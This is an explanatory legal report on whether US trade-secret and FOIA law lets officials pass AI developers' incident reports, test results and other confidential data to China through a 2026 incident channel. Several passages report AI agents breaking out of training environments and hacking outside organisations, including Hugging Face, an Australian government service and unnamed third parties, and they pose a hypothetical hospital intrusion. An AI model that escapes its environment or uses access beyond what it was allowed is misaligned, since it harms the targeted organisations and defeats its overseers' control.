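# Trade-secret law and the sharing of AI company information between rival governments

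## What company information do governments hold, and why would they give it to a rival state?

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence rely heavily on that protection, but they also give governments a growing amount of confidential information. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document how they trained them and to report serious incidents. Officials therefore hold test results, incident reports and technical records that no competitor has seen. In this report, a rival state is a foreign state whose government or companies compete with the developer's home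 country in advanced AI. Whether a government may share company information with a rival state was a mostly hypothetical question until September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to start warning each other about AI incidents.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) trace the idea of an official AI dialogue to May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing without formalising it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work.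 Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. On the same day Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

The formal agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House also announced the channel and added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and to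 set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two governments have agreed that they may send each other messages, but they have not publicly settled what those messages would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. China's public summary did not list model testing among the subjects.

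It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

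### Why the channel depends on companies

Diplomats would call the incident channel a confidence-building measure, which is a step, such as a notification or data exchange, intended to reduce mistrust or miscalculation between states. Such a measure needn't limit weapons or settle a dispute. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made the same case for AI notifications, telling Lim and Kok that such notices require the two countries only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first.

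In July 2026 a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the target had been a server at a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American infrastructure and would have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one of them could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A prompt message with the right facts might prevent that mistake.

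A government knows about its own troop manoeuvres because it commands the troops, but the US government did not run the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The best evidence of what those agents did, and of whether anyone had told them to do it, was in OpenAI's records. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), published by the German Marshall Fund, lists similar incidents. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations that month, and Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. A channel between governments can carry only what the governments know, and they know about incidents like these mostly from what companies have told them. Lim and Kok name private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the plan.

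Roytburg reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a global alert system to the UN Security Council in September, together with ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called there for fast, shared incident reporting. Their speeches suggest that at least two of the leading American developers might consent to a government passing on some incident notices. But a speech is not company consent, which is a developer's written agreement that a government may pass specified information to a named recipient.

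They have equally concrete reasons to hold back. On 8 September three US agencies, among them the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, the government that would receive notices through the incident channel has been tolerating theft from the same American companies the notices would describe. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Whether that is feasible depends on what counts as sensitive, for which the law has fairly exact categories.

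### Trade secrets and confidential business information

Nearly any kind of business, technical or scientific information can be a trade secret under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839) if it passes three tests.

The first is secrecy, which requires that other people who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, such as studying a product they have bought. Secrecy is relative, so a fact that a thousand employees know can still be secret if competitors don't know it.

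The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements help show this. An owner who gives the information to a regulator under a promise of confidentiality normally still meets this requirement, but giving it to someone with no duty to keep it secret can end the protection.

Finally, the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others do not know it. A developer may want to hide the fact that its model broke into a hospital's network, but that fact alone probably does not qualify if the only harm from disclosure is embarrassment. The method the model used to break in is more likely to qualify.

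The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, contains much the same three tests and binds both the United States and China. This gives the two countries a common starting point, though their courts and officials may apply it differently.

Confidential business information is company information that a government must or may keep from disclosure. It includes trade secrets and material that might fail one of the three tests for a trade secret, such as a release schedule, the terms of a contract, or an incident report that a company submitted in confidence. An official deciding what to send abroad usually needs to consider this whole class, because sharing an incident report may still be restricted even if it contains no trade secret.

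AI developers rely on secrecy partly because patents and copyright suit them poorly. A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of exclusive rights, but the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. That disclosure is hard to justify for a training technique that may be obsolete in two years, and that a competitor could copy inside its own data centre without outsiders being able to tell. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, which include many software methods. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the underlying method. It is also unclear whether copyright covers a trained model's internal numbers, since US law requires a human author and an automated process sets the numbers.

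A trade secret needs no application, has no expiry date, and can cover a list of failed experiments as well as a successful recipe. It gives no protection against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently or takes apart a lawfully bought product to see how it works. The owner may also lose everything if a rival reads the secret, because the disclosure cannot be undone. A patent owner loses nothing when a rival reads the patent, since publishing the invention was a condition of getting it.

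### Four items a government might send

What a competitor could learn varies enormously with the kind of information, and four examples cover most of the range.

The first is an incident notice, a short message giving the date, the developer, the system affected, what the model did and whether the developer has contained it. For example, EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. Now that OpenAI has disclosed this, a notice repeating it would contain no secret. But a competitor reading a notice sent on the day of discovery could have inferred that OpenAI had a model capable of such an intrusion, perhaps one it had not announced, and that its training exercises could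 reach the live internet. Other developers can also get some idea of how many copies of a model OpenAI was running together from the figure of 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. The most damaging content would be an account of how the model escaped, which a competitor could study to learn OpenAI's methods and a hostile intelligence service could study to find OpenAI's weaknesses.

A dangerous-capability test result records how well a model performs at something harmful, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a biological weapon. If an unreleased model completed 14 of 20 simulated intrusions in a government test, a competitor who saw only the score could judge how far ahead the developer is and roughly what it is about to release. With the full record, including the prompts and the model's step-by-step attempts, the competitor could also learn which techniques draw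 out the ability and which safeguards fail. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can run a similar test, which makes it harder to argue that the result is not readily ascertainable and so still a trade secret.

A training-compute figure is a single number, the count of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. It looks harmless, and some developers have published theirs. But the number is tied to other things a developer may want to hide. For the standard design of large language model, a common approximation is

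C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from counting operations per parameter per token: about two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training procedure corrects it. Suppose a government sends the figure 6 × 10²⁵, and a competitor has already estimated from the model's speed and price that it uses about 500 billion parameters at a time. Dividing gives 2 × 10¹³, or 20 trillion tokens of training data. The competitor can also turn the figure into hardware. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, which is 20,000 chips working for nearly three months. And by setting the compute beside the model's published scores, the competitor can estimate how efficient the developer's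 methods are, which is probably the most valuable inference of the lot. All of this is approximate, and a competitor with good estimates of its own would gain less. Whether a given compute figure is a trade secret therefore depends on how precise it is and how much is already public.

Model weights are the parameters a model learns in training. Someone with a copy, the software to run it and enough chips can use the model without paying for it, adapt it to new purposes and train away its safeguards. The copy would not include the training data or methods. For a developer that keeps its model closed, the weights hold nearly all the value of its investment. Other developers release their weights openly, and weights that anyone can download are not secret. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that his team had fought off the July attack with an openly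 released Chinese model. No incident channel would need closed weights, and even a developer sympathetic to the channel would refuse to share them.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Arguments about sharing often treat "disclosure" as one act, when a government can do at least four different things with a company's information.

A government can publish the company information it holds. Publication ends the information's secrecy for everyone at once, and no later promise or court order can restore it. Releasing a document to a single requester under a freedom-of-information law has much the same effect, because the requester is free to pass it on.

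A government can share the information in confidence with an ally. It can remain a trade secret as long as the receiving officials have a duty to keep it confidential and do so. The developer probably does business in the allied country, knows its courts and might have a remedy there if the information leaks.

When a government shares a developer's trade secrets with a rival state in confidence, it marks the document confidential and the receiving government promises to respect the marking. But a trade secret is valuable because certain people don't know it, especially the rival state's companies. The developer has to rely on that state to withhold useful information from its own industry. If the information leaks, the developer has little chance of proving it and perhaps no chance of compensation. Whether the information stays secret depends more on whether the rival state's officials keep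 the promise than on how it is worded.

The last possibility is to send the information to an international body, whose staff could examine it and pass on only their conclusions. The protection would depend on the body's rules, security and membership. Its staff may include nationals of the rival state, and international organisations are commonly immune from lawsuits, which would leave a harmed developer with nobody to sue. States also disagree about which body to use. Asked about the new dialogue, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun restated China's view that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and an American developer would see little difference between a transfer to that organisation and a transfer to Beijing, since it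 has 29 member countries but, as Roytburg notes, no major Western democracy among them.

A legal rule about one of these acts may not apply to the others. For example, a statute that lets an agency refuse a journalist's request for a test result does not by itself forbid the agency to show the result to a foreign government. Permission to share the result with an ally is also not evidence of permission to share it with a rival.

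Classification and export controls can also block a transfer that trade-secret law would allow. Officials classify information to protect national security, and giving classified information to a foreign government requires separate authorisation, whoever the information originally came from. A government test of how much a model helps with weapons design could well produce a classified result. Export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods and technology, including technical know-how, to particular countries. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. A developer's consent can remove its objection to sharing a trade secret, but the transfer may still need an export licence or authorisation to release classified information.

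## Do US secrecy laws forbid officials to share company secrets with another state?

Congress set no general rule for officials who want to give a company's report to a foreign government. It wrote the main US secrecy laws with journalists, competitors and corrupt tax collectors in mind, and lawyers have to work out the answer from those. The most important is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that probably forbids such a transfer unless another law authorises it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a law for this purpose, and whether a promise between two presidents could be one.

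### What an agency may keep from the public

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person (which includes companies). The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, a guide for agencies, explains that "trade secret" is defined more narrowly here than in ordinary trade-secret law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many suits against agencies, limits the term to things like a formula or process for making a product. In 2001 that court refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets, since they described the finished product rather than how the manufacturer made it. An AI model's score on a hacking test seems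 similar, since it describes how the finished model performs. Companies therefore rely mostly on the exemption's protection for commercial or financial information, where disputes have usually been about the meaning of "confidential".

For decades, courts generally applied a test from 1974. Information a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. From 1992, the D.C. Circuit applied a looser test to information a company had volunteered, allowing an agency to withhold it if the company did not customarily publish it.

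The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in every year from the national food-stamp programme. The department refused. The trial judge ordered it to release the figures because, although they might help a shop's rivals a little, the judge did not think the harm would be substantial. A grocers' trade association appealed after the department chose not to. The Supreme Court sided with the grocers because it found no competitive-harm requirement in the ordinary meaning of "confidential" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private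 and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

Incident reports that a developer otherwise keeps private, and sends to CAISI under a promise of confidentiality, easily pass this test. The ruling probably mattered most for information that companies must submit by law, since the D.C. Circuit was already lenient about volunteered information. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the wider exemption might make some companies more willing to give the government information. They would presumably become less willing if the government passed that information to a rival state.

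Some AI incident reports may fail another part of the test, which requires the information to be commercial. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies on airline flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that did not arise naturally from the business of flying. An AI agent's break-in might be a chance event of this kind. But the D.C. Circuit treated safety reports from nuclear power plants as commercial because their release could materially affect the plants' owners.

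The most recent appellate ruling on what counts as commercial information is also among the narrowest. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, Judge Johnstone (2025) held for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, that information is commercial only if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Journalists had asked for reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces, and the Labor Department had withheld 16,755 of them after 4,141 contractors objected. The department argued that one contractor's headcount revealed how many hours of security guards' time it could sell. The court was unconvinced, because the reports left out the guards' schedules, wages and places of work. A report of a fault in a model that customers already use could well qualify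 as commercial, since Johnstone counted records of a product's health and safety experience. A report of what an unreleased model did during training would be harder to fit within the definition.

It is also unclear whether CAISI's own test results count as information obtained from a company. In 1969 a court treated the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid tests as government information, because the makers had supplied only the hearing aids and government staff had done the testing. But in 2004 the Ninth Circuit applied Exemption 4 to a raisin company's quality sheets, even though government inspectors had filled them in at the plant. If a developer gives CAISI access to a model and CAISI's staff run the test, the score resembles the hearing-aid results. Exemption 4 much more clearly covers a CAISI summary of the developer's own tests, because the Department of Justice guide treats government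 summaries of company information as information from the company.

### Why an exemption is not a prohibition

None of this stops an agency from disclosing the information, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had government contracts, so it had to file reports on its hiring of women and minorities. In 1975 a defence agency told the company it would soon release two such documents about a car plant in Delaware, and Chrysler sued to stop it. Lawyers call this a "reverse-FOIA" suit, because the plaintiff wants the agency to keep the record secret.

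Chrysler first argued that Exemption 4 required secrecy. The Court unanimously rejected this in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. FOIA requires agencies to disclose records, and the exemptions only limit that duty. An agency may still release an exempt record if no other law prevents it. FOIA also empowers courts to order disclosure but not to forbid it. So Exemption 4 does not forbid an official to share a test result with Beijing.

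Sending a company's record to a rival state might make it harder to refuse the next person who asks for it. A journalist could argue that the record is no longer confidential in any useful sense, but the closest well-known precedent goes against that argument. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), campaigners sought reconnaissance photographs that the US ambassador had shown to delegates at the UN Security Council, including those of Russia and China, as evidence of mass killings in Bosnia. The D.C. Circuit held that showing the photographs to foreign diplomats had not put them in the public domain, and let the government withhold them. The case is an imperfect guide to company records because the photographs were classified. But the *Argus Leader* test also favours secrecy, since it depends on how the owner treats the information, and a developer doesn't stop treating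 a report as private because an official has sent it abroad.

The journalist's better argument comes from a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which lets an agency withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. The journalist could argue that publishing a report would do little further harm once the Chinese government has it. The agency could reply that publication would still do a lot of harm if the developer's American competitors have not seen the report.

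Company consent needs careful drafting for the same reason. In a case about old aircraft blueprints, the Tenth Circuit reasoned that documents stop being secret if their owner permits the government to lend or release them to the public. A developer that allows CAISI to send a report to one named foreign ministry has not given that permission, but one that signs a general release may have.

### What the Trade Secrets Act covers

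The prohibition comes from section 1905 of the federal criminal code, known as the Trade Secrets Act. It applies to officers and employees of the United States and its agencies, and to a few others, such as private-sector staff on assignment to an agency. It does not mention ordinary contractors, although their contracts may bind them to secrecy.

An official commits the offence by disclosing information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". That wording has no exception for allies or for recipients who promise confidentiality, so giving the information privately to one foreign ministry counts as disclosure, just as publishing it does.

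The Act covers anything an official learns through the job about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus, identity, confidential statistics, income or spending. The word "operations" alone would cover almost any incident report. The Act also expressly includes what officials learn from an agency's own examinations, so its wording covers a CAISI test score even if the hearing-aid ruling puts that score outside Exemption 4.

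A convicted official must be dismissed and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company was harmed. But in *United States v. Wallington* (1989), the Fifth Circuit read the Act to require proof that the official knew the information was confidential, meaning that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade its release. Under that reading, an official who sends a notice on a superior's written instructions would have a fair defence, even if the instructions were unlawful.

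Read literally, the Act would make it a crime to mention that a company exists. Courts have avoided that result by tying the Act to Exemption 4, and the leading case is *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987). Three affiliated insurance companies objected when the group Women Employed asked for their hiring records. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* recounts that the government had argued that the Act covered no more than the three older statutes Congress merged to create it. After reviewing that history, the D.C. Circuit disagreed and held that the Act is "at least co-extensive" with Exemption 4. The companies still lost, because the Labor Department had reasonably found that their records fell outside the exemption.

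Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act in effect requires it to, by making it a crime to release the same record without authority. The D.C. Circuit stated in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall* (1995) that once a company shows that its material falls within Exemption 4, the government may not release it.

Information outside the exemption is usually outside the Trade Secrets Act too. If no other exemption applies, FOIA requires the agency to release the record, and that obligation gives it legal authority to do so. The Chinese embassy could request the record from any agency except an intelligence agency, because a 2002 amendment bars intelligence agencies from answering foreign governments. The trial court in the workforce-reports case also concluded that the Act gave the data no independent protection (Blutstein 2023, *Court opinion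 issued Dec. 22, 2023*).

The Act may no longer cover everything in Exemption 4. When the D.C. Circuit decided *CNA*, the exemption protected compulsory submissions mostly where release would do real damage. Since 2019 it has included whatever a company keeps private and submits under an assurance of privacy. If the two laws still match, the Supreme Court expanded a crime in 2019 by interpreting a different statute, without any action by Congress. Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* lists no amendments to section 1905 since 2008. Courts usually resolve serious doubts about the reach of a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so an official could argue that the Act doesn't cover private information whose release would be harmless.

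The *Widnall* judges had already wondered in a footnote whether the Trade Secrets Act still matched Exemption 4 in scope after the D.C. Circuit widened the exemption in 1992, and the Justice Department's guide also lists a Seventh Circuit decision as casting doubt on the match. But nearly every court to consider the question has treated the two as matching, so for now an agency lawyer would be unwise to advise otherwise.

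### What *Chrysler* requires before an official may disclose

Chrysler's second argument was that the Trade Secrets Act barred the release. The government gave two answers, and the Supreme Court rejected both.

First, the government suggested that the Act only prohibited leaks and did not apply to disclosures approved by the head of an agency. The history gave this some support. The Act's earliest predecessor, from 1864, applied to federal tax collectors, and in 1894 one senator still worried about leaving taxpayers to "the tender mercies of poorly paid revenue agents". But another predecessor expressly bound the members of a federal commission as well as their staff. The Court refused to hold that an agency head's approval makes a disclosure "authorized by law". A cabinet secretary's approval would therefore not be enough to make a notice to Beijing lawful.

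The government also relied on a Labor Department regulation that allowed public inspection of contractors' reports. The Court agreed that a regulation can be a "law" under the Act, but only if it meets three conditions. It must be a substantive rule, meaning one that affects people's rights and obligations, not just a statement of policy. Congress must have granted the power to make it. And the agency must follow the proper procedure, which normally means publishing a draft and inviting comments.

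The Labor Department's rule failed for lack of statutory authority and for defective procedure. The department relied on a presidential order against discrimination by contractors, but the Court could not find any statute behind that order in which Congress had considered the release of confidential business information. The grant of authority did not have to be specific, as long as a court could reasonably conclude that it contemplated the regulation. But the Court refused to assume that a power to collect information includes a power to disclose it. It also rejected, as a source of authority, the general "housekeeping" statute under which every department manages its own files.

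Chrysler won on this point, but the Court held that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act (section 1905), which only prosecutors can enforce directly. A company can instead use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, to ask a court to review the agency's decision. That Act requires agency action to be in accordance with law, and a disclosure that violates section 1905 is not. In *CNA* the D.C. Circuit confirmed that judges normally review the agency's file and don't hear the evidence afresh.

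That remedy helps only a company that knows about the disclosure beforehand. A 1987 executive order generally requires an agency to notify a company and consider its objections before releasing its confidential business information to a FOIA requester, and 4,141 contractors used this process to object to the release of their workforce reports. Because the order covers only FOIA requests, it gives a developer no right to warning before an official sends the developer's report through a diplomatic channel. After the transfer, a judge can do very little, since the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages.

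### Which instruments could authorise a transfer abroad?

*Chrysler* was about releasing documents to the American public, and the Court had no reason to consider treaties or diplomacy. Its reasoning is easy to apply to some foreign transfers, but applying it to others is quite speculative.

The safest authority for sharing company secrets with another state is a statute that specifically allows it. Congress has passed several such statutes for particular regulators, and an official who stays within one of them commits no offence. A vaguer statute, such as one telling the Commerce Department to cooperate with other countries on AI safety, would be harder to rely on. The department could argue that it cannot cooperate without exchanging information and that *Chrysler* does not require a specific grant. A developer would answer that countries can cooperate on test methods and definitions without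 sharing companies' secrets. The developer probably has the stronger argument, especially if the recipient is a rival state, because courts would hesitate to read such an unusual power into general language.

The department could also make a regulation if it had a suitable statute to base it on. It might avoid the delay of public comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a foreign-affairs function of the United States. But the exemption covers only procedure. The department would still need authority from Congress, and the lack of that authority was the deeper problem in *Chrysler*.

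Courts can apply some treaties, known as self-executing, without further legislation. Once two-thirds of the Senate has approved such a treaty and the President has ratified it, it has the same rank as a federal statute. If it required the parties to exchange incident reports, it would almost certainly be a "law" under section 1905. Such a treaty can override a statute, so it would be odd if it could not satisfy an exception within one. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in his *Chrysler* concurrence that Congress meant to allow only disclosures that congressional action contemplates. That could be read to exclude treaties, because the House of Representatives does not vote on them, but Marshall was contrasting Congress with agencies that write their own exceptions.

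If a treaty isn't self-executing, the United States is obliged to the other country to carry it out, but the treaty does not become domestic law until Congress passes implementing legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not make such a treaty domestic law on his own by ordering state courts to comply with it. One could still argue that such a treaty authorises a transfer, because section 1905 requires only authorisation, which is less than a rule that a court could enforce, and the Constitution calls all treaties the supreme law of the land. That reading is possible but hard to reconcile with *Medellín*, and a cautious government would wait for the legislation.

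Executive agreements bind the United States internationally without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. If a statute or treaty authorises the agreement in advance, it can also supply the authority to transfer company secrets. It is disputed whether an agreement that rests on the President's own constitutional powers can supply that authority.

The best precedent for the government is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States agreed with Iran to end lawsuits by American companies and send their claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the President's power to suspend the companies' claims. The government could argue that a president who can suspend a company's lawsuit to settle a crisis with a hostile state can surely share a company's incident report to prevent one.

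But the Court stressed in *Dames & Moore* that Congress had accepted the settlement of claims by executive agreement over many years. Congress has not shown similar acceptance of giving away company secrets, and section 1905 suggests the opposite. In 1953 the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because it conflicted with a federal statute, although the Supreme Court later decided the case on other grounds. The government can reply that there is no conflict here, since the Act allows disclosure that is "authorized by law", so the only question is whether an executive agreement is law. That argument is respectable, but it resembles the one about the presidential order in *Chrysler*, which failed for lack of a link to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether an executive agreement can authorise disclosure under the Act, but the developer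 seems to have a somewhat stronger case.

A political commitment, such as a joint statement after a summit, gives officials much less authority to disclose secrets. The governments intend to honour it but not to be legally bound by it, so it creates no law. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report many significant non-binding instruments to Congress, but Congress doesn't authorise a disclosure by receiving such a report.

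The President's own power over foreign affairs might also permit disclosure. The President speaks for the nation in diplomacy, and warning another nuclear power that an intrusion was an accident is close to the core of that role, so a statute that prevented the warning might be unconstitutional as applied. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, reasoned similarly in 2000. It concluded that information from court-approved wiretaps could be so important to national security or foreign relations that the President could have it passed to intelligence agencies despite a statute restricting its use, though only in extraordinary circumstances. It's also doubtful whether section 1905 binds the President personally, since the President is not obviously an "officer or employee" and a trial judge probably could not impose the statute's penalty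 of removal from office on a President.

However, the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations, and a law about what officials do with company information is an ordinary use of that power. Under Justice Robert Jackson's framework in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel-seizure case, presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. Marshall similarly wrote in his concurrence that, whatever inherent power agencies have to release information, section 1905 forbids the release unless something else authorises it. But he expressly left open whether a presidential order always needs statutory authority.

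The Supreme Court has never decided how section 1905 and the foreign-affairs power interact. The President's claim seems strong for a single urgent warning but weak for a routine exchange of test results, where there is time to ask Congress for a statute or the developer for consent.

### Why the espionage laws do not settle the question

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 appears to apply, since it covers giving trade secrets to foreign governments. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, section 1831, punishes anyone who knowingly sends a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. A companion offence, theft of trade secrets, carries up to 10 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the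 companion offence requires that the offender intend to benefit someone economically and at least know that the owner will be injured, whereas economic espionage requires only an intended benefit to a foreign power. An official who tells Beijing how an American model broke into a Chinese server benefits the Chinese government, in a sense.

Section 1833(a)(1) removes most of the risk that officials would be prosecuted under the Economic Espionage Act for sharing company secrets with another state. It provides that the chapter does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity of the United States". The exception covers only transfers that are already lawful, and whether a transfer is lawful depends on section 1905. If a statute or treaty permits the transfer, the Act adds no obstacle. If nothing permits it, an official who sent a true trade secret could in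 theory face a much heavier sentence than the one year under section 1905. A prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the offence, and many incident notices contain no trade secret.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't help the developer either. It lets owners of trade secrets sue people who misappropriate them, but Congress placed that right in the same chapter, and the exception in section 1833 applies to private suits as well as prosecutions. A developer could try to argue that an unlawful transfer falls outside the exception, but it would still face the federal government's immunity from suit, which the Act did not clearly waive. The Act also protects individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected crime. That protection doesn't extend to disclosures to foreign officials, so it would not cover an engineer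 who wrote directly to a ministry in Beijing.

### An incident notice to Beijing

Suppose a developer reports to CAISI, in confidence, an accident during an overnight test. Agents running on an unreleased model got into a server at a hospital in Chengdu. About 400 copies of the model took part, and the developer cut them off after five hours. The report names the developer, describes the software flaw the agents found, and lists the steps they took to exploit it. An American official wants to forward the report through the new incident channel.

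As far as the public announcements show, that channel rests on a political commitment. If so, the dialogue gives the official no authority under the Trade Secrets Act, and neither would instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Without statutory authority or the company's consent, forwarding the whole report would probably be unlawful. The step-by-step account and the number of copies are details a developer would keep private, and both reveal something about a product it is preparing to sell. A developer relying on Ninth Circuit law would find it harder to show that these details are commercial, since the model is not yet on the market.

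Other parts of the message carry much less risk. The hospital may already know from its own logs when the intrusion happened and which files the agents opened. The の statement most important for avoiding a dangerous misunderstanding, that no part of the US government ordered the intrusion, is the government's own information. Naming the developer is riskier than it looks. A court in Washington once allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a cybersecurity programme because disclosure could have affected them commercially.

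If the official wants to send more, the quickest lawful route is to ask the developer for written consent. Section 1905 does not mention consent, and a private agreement is not a law, so consent does not itself count as legal authorization. But courts read the Act as protecting confidential information, and a developer would struggle to claim that a report is confidential from a recipient it has approved in writing. Consent also removes the risk of a suit by the developer, the only private party likely to bring one.

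Suppose instead that the developer refuses and the official sends the report anyway. If the developer learns of the plan in time, it can ask a judge for an emergency order and has a good chance of getting one, unless the judge is reluctant to interfere with diplomacy during a crisis. If it learns of the transfer a week later, these statutes give it no effective way to undo the damage. Prosecution is unlikely while the administration that approved the notice is in office, since that administration controls the prosecutors. But the usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, longer than a presidential term, so a career official might reasonably ask for a written legal opinion before sending the report.

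## What confidentiality has the United States promised AI developers?

The United States has made AI developers several promises of confidentiality rather than one that covers the whole government. The promises vary in strength, and which one applies depends on how an agency obtained the information. The strictest covers information that a company volunteers under a certain kind of research agreement. Officials have more freedom with information they can demand, because the main federal statutes that let them demand it also let the President or a cabinet secretary lift the secrecy for the sake of national defence or the national interest.

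### Information that developers volunteer

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. CAISI may test the companies' models before and after release and do research on them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

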